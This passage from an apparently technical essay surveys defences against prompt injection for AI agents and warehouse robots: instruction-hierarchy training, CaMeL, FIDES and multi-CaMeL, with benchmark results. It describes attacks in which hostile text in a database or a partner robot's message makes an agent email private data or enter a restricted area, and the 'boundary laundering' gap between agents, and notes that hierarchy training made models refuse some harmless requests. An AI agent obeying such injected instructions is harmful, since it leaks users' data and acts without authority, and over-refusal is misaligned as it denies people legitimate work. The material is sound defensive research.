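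Companies are acting before the guidance is finished. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) describes a platform that combines controls on running agents with optional hardware monitoring. Separate products may solve the problem within each firm but leave robots from different firms unable to read one another's records.

### Training the planner to rank its sources

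A record of origin is useful only if something acts on it. One approach is to train the language model to give some sources priority over others. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to put the developer's standing instructions first, then the user's messages, then the results of tools such as a web search.

The training examples taught the model to follow a lower-ranked instruction if it was consistent with the higher-ranked ones, and otherwise to answer as though it had never seen the instruction. The researchers treated every instruction on a web page as conflicting. The trained model was 63% better at resisting attempts to extract its standing instructions and over 30% better at resisting jailbreaks, but it also refused some harmless requests.

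In a more recent version, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the ranking precisely. Start with B, the set of all possible responses, and take the sources in order of rank. If C is the set of responses that satisfy the next source's instructions, then

new B = B ∩ C if B and C overlap, and B otherwise.

An instruction therefore applies unless it conflicts with a higher-ranked one. If a robot's standing instructions never mention the charging area, a stranger's request to enter it conflicts with nothing and stays in force. The rule resolves conflicts between instructions, but it doesn't establish that a stranger may give any. Wallace and colleagues' stricter treatment of web pages would be safer for signs and for messages from other firms' robots.

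Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini against an automated attacker that kept adjusting its attacks. Across 16 benchmarks, the share of cases in which the model followed the ranking rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. On OpenAI's own fixed set of prompt injections against agents, its score rose from 44% to 100%.

People who could revise their attacks did better than the fixed attacks. The researchers paid 127 workers to attack the models. The workers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, although they averaged 52 attempts per task on the trained model and 33 on the original. With a second model checking the answers, they succeeded on 7.1%. These results are more relevant to a warehouse than the perfect score, because an attacker there could also revise a sign.

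The training had a modest cost. The model's answers beat those of an older model, o1, in 66% of comparisons, down from 71%.

The ranking also depends on software outside the model, which marks each piece of text with its source. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a trained model gives more influence to any text marked as privileged, even if the mark is wrong. If a program pasted a partner robot's message into the place reserved for the dispatcher, the training would make the robot more likely to obey it. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) found that even with correct marks, a model can give too much weight to the lower-ranked request.

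Three or four ranks may also be too few for a mixed fleet, which has to distinguish between its dispatcher, its own robots, partner firms and strangers. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the method to five ranks.

### Enforcing the ranking outside the planner

The other approach limits what can happen if the model is fooled. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, uses two language models. The first receives only the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, and writes a short program for the job. The second extracts values from untrusted material but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and passes the values along without showing them to the first model.

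*CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, explains that the interpreter attaches two tags to each value, one for where it came from and one for who may read it. Before each tool call, a short piece of ordinary code called a policy checks the requested action and the tags, then returns "allow" or "deny". For a robot, a policy might allow a move into the charging area only if the destination came from the dispatcher.

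FIDES, a system from Microsoft, also labels data but lets the planner respond to results as they arrive. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe the label as the set of parties who could have influenced a piece of data. When the system combines two pieces, it also combines the sets:

{dispatcher} ∪ {partner's robot} = {dispatcher, partner's robot}.

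The simplest version uses two labels, "trusted" and "untrusted", and marks a result as trusted only if all its inputs were trusted. A policy can then block important actions whenever the planner has read untrusted input.

If applied strictly, this would block nearly everything a robot does after it looks around. FIDES therefore puts untrusted text in a closed container, which the planner can pass to a tool without reading. If the planner needs to know something about the contents, it can ask an isolated model, which may have to answer in a fixed form such as yes or no. A policy can accept such an answer even though it came from an untrusted source, because a single yes or no cannot contain a new instruction.

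Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. The completion rates below were measured without an attack and are unweighted averages over the four types of task.

| System | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary planner | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary planner with labels and policies | 0 | 42% |
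| FIDES without policies | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES with policies | 0 | 50% |

The policies stopped the attacks, and the containers recovered some of the lost tasks. With the stronger o1 model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary planner with policies grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. Completing half the tasks is still a poor result for a system intended for everyday use.

The zeros also depend on favourable conditions. Costa and colleagues labelled as untrusted every data field that AgentDojo's attacks use, so no attack could arrive through a trusted field. A warehouse operator has to guess which signs, messages and sensors an attacker can reach. The researchers also checked by hand attacks that the benchmark had scored as successes, and discounted three on the full system. They left out the fixed-form answers, which AgentDojo's tasks mostly didn't need, so these results don't show how well a robot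 could use them.

In a direct comparison on a small Llama model, *The Framing Gap* (2026) found that attacks leaked a secret 32.5% of the time despite a leading trained defence, and never with a simplified version of CaMeL's split. The split's advantage here doesn't depend on how persuasive the attack is, because the model that reads the hostile text can't reach the secret.

### When protected agents pass work on

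CaMeL alone would not have stopped the cleaning robot's mistake. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* demonstrates the same failure with three software agents, each protected by CaMeL. One agent read a database containing hostile text. A coordinator had the results summarised and put the summary into a written request to the third agent, which sends messages. The first two agents' planners never saw the hostile text, but the third agent's planner received it as part of a request it treated as its user's order. That planner then added a step that emailed private data to the attacker.

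The paper calls this "boundary laundering". Its solution, multi-CaMeL, divides each message between agents into two parts. The first contains the instruction, and the interpreter rejects it if any of it came from a tool's output. The second contains data, which keeps its tags and stays hidden from the receiving planner. The researchers ran 949 attack cases on each of five models:

| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
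|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

All the attacks that got past ordinary CaMeL exploited the gap between agents. The gap seldom mattered in this benchmark, but an attacker who knew about it could target it every time.

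GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without help, but new models may still need the defence. These were fixed attacks from an older benchmark, and GPT-5.4 had done much worse in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*.

The drop in completed tasks mentioned earlier comes mostly from fixing the plan in advance. Across 112 industrial maintenance tasks, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and protecting the messages between agents lowered it by only another 3.2. Operators who already accept CaMeL's restrictions therefore have little reason to leave those messages unprotected.

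The tests used no policies, so they measured only whether hostile text could add new actions to a plan. They also covered only teams in which each agent has one superior. Robots that message one another directly have no such chain of command, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* leaves that case for future work.

### A blocked aisle and a restricted zone

Suppose the dispatcher has ordered courier robot 3 to take a parcel to bay 2. On the way, a partner firm's robot reports that aisle 6 is blocked and asks the courier to go through the charging area instead. The courier may not enter that area without the dispatcher's permission. It should consider the report when choosing a route, but should not treat the partner robot's request as that permission.

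With a trained planner, the software would put the rule about the charging area in the standing instructions, the dispatcher's order in the user's message, and the partner's message among the tool results. A well-trained model would probably take aisle 8 and ignore the partner's request. This approach requires few resources and handles unexpected situations well. But someone must have written the rule down, the software must label the message correctly, and the model must ignore the request however the partner's robot words it. If any of these fails and there is no other check, the courier drives into the charging area.

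With labels and policies, the planner would write its program before any model read the partner's message. The program might send the courier down aisle 6 if it is clear or aisle 8 if it isn't, and make the courier stop and call the dispatcher if both are blocked. An isolated model would read the message and answer only whether aisle 6 is blocked. Its answer would carry the partner's label, and the policy would let that answer determine which of two permitted routes the courier takes. The request would have no effect because the program has no step for it.

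The charging area's door would provide another barrier. Its controller would check for a delegation record from the dispatcher, which the partner's message can't supply, so the courier would stay outside even if its planner had made a mistake.

If the charging area is the only way through, the courier can ask for access. SpruceID, a digital identity company, recommended in comments to NIST that an agent send such a request to a human approver or another authorised agent. The request should make sense to someone who hasn't followed the conversation. For example, the dispatcher might see that courier 3 wants ten minutes in the charging area because a partner's robot reports two blocked aisles. If dispatchers get dozens of these requests a day, they will start approving them without reading, a problem NIST warns about and calls consent fatigue. Approving common detours in advance would be better.

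The two methods work well together because training can help the planner use the report sensibly, but only the fixed check should decide who enters the charging area.

### Problems with labels, and some answers

Labels tend to spread until nearly everything is untrusted. As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose a planner bases each decision on 20 pieces of information, and each has a 5% chance of being untrusted. If the chances are independent, the share of decisions that remain fully trusted is

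0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%.

Closed containers and yes-or-no answers slow this down, and a policy can ignore provenance labels for harmless actions such as stopping. Jobs in which untrusted text has to determine what the robot does remain difficult. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) notes that a two-model design has no solution for tasks whose sequence of actions appears only in untrusted data. A parcel label that names a bay is manageable because the bay can fill a blank in an existing plan, but a person would have to approve a page of handling instructions taped to a crate.

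Labels can also disappear when software summarises text or transcribes speech. The program that runs the summariser or speech recogniser can prevent this by copying the input's label onto the output, rather than relying on the model to do so. This works inside a robot and over a network, but speech carries no label, so a robot should label the origin of any spoken order as unknown.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* acknowledges that multi-CaMeL shares a known weakness in CaMeL's interpreter, which can miss untrusted influence on a value. Suppose a program starts with "no detour" and changes this only if a partner reports a blockage. If the partner reports that the aisle is clear, the program leaves the value unchanged and still labelled as trusted, even though the partner's report decided it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) offers a way to rule this out by proving that, in its system, changing untrusted data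 can't affect any value that tests as trusted. Such a proof covers the labelling rules, but somebody still has to apply the right label to data as it comes in from the camera.

Makers would also have to agree on a format, and progress on A2A and at NIST suggests that this will take years. A site can start before then by treating every message that lacks a readable record as untrusted. Each firm could then translate its own labels where its robots join the site's network. The site shouldn't accept another firm's "trusted" label without checking what it covers, because a dispatcher the courier firm trusts has no authority over the site's charging area. These rules would be inconvenient for partners at first, which might encourage them to adopt a common format.

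The most basic objection is that a report can be false even when its origin is correctly identified. The partner's robot may really have sent the message that aisle 6 is blocked when the aisle is clear. Labels can't prevent this, but they can limit the damage to a detour. The courier can also use them to identify the sender and look for confirmation from another firm's robot. A yes-or-no answer can still be dangerous if the question is badly chosen. A partner's robot can reasonably influence which aisle the courier takes, but it should not influence whether the courier treats the space ahead as free of people.

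None of the studies of CaMeL, FIDES or their successors described here reports a test on a physical robot. The closest robotic evidence comes from Nagaraja and colleagues' simulated kitchen, which used separate planner calls to keep one robot's observations from another robot but did not label them. Office tasks also leave out much of what makes a robot's job difficult. A courier robot may have to change its plan several times a minute as people and pallets move, and each new plan it makes after reading an untrusted message raises the labelling problem again. A useful first test would give a few physical robots ordinary deliveries, real signs and an occasional false report, then count the wrong movements and the deliveries that the labels prevented.
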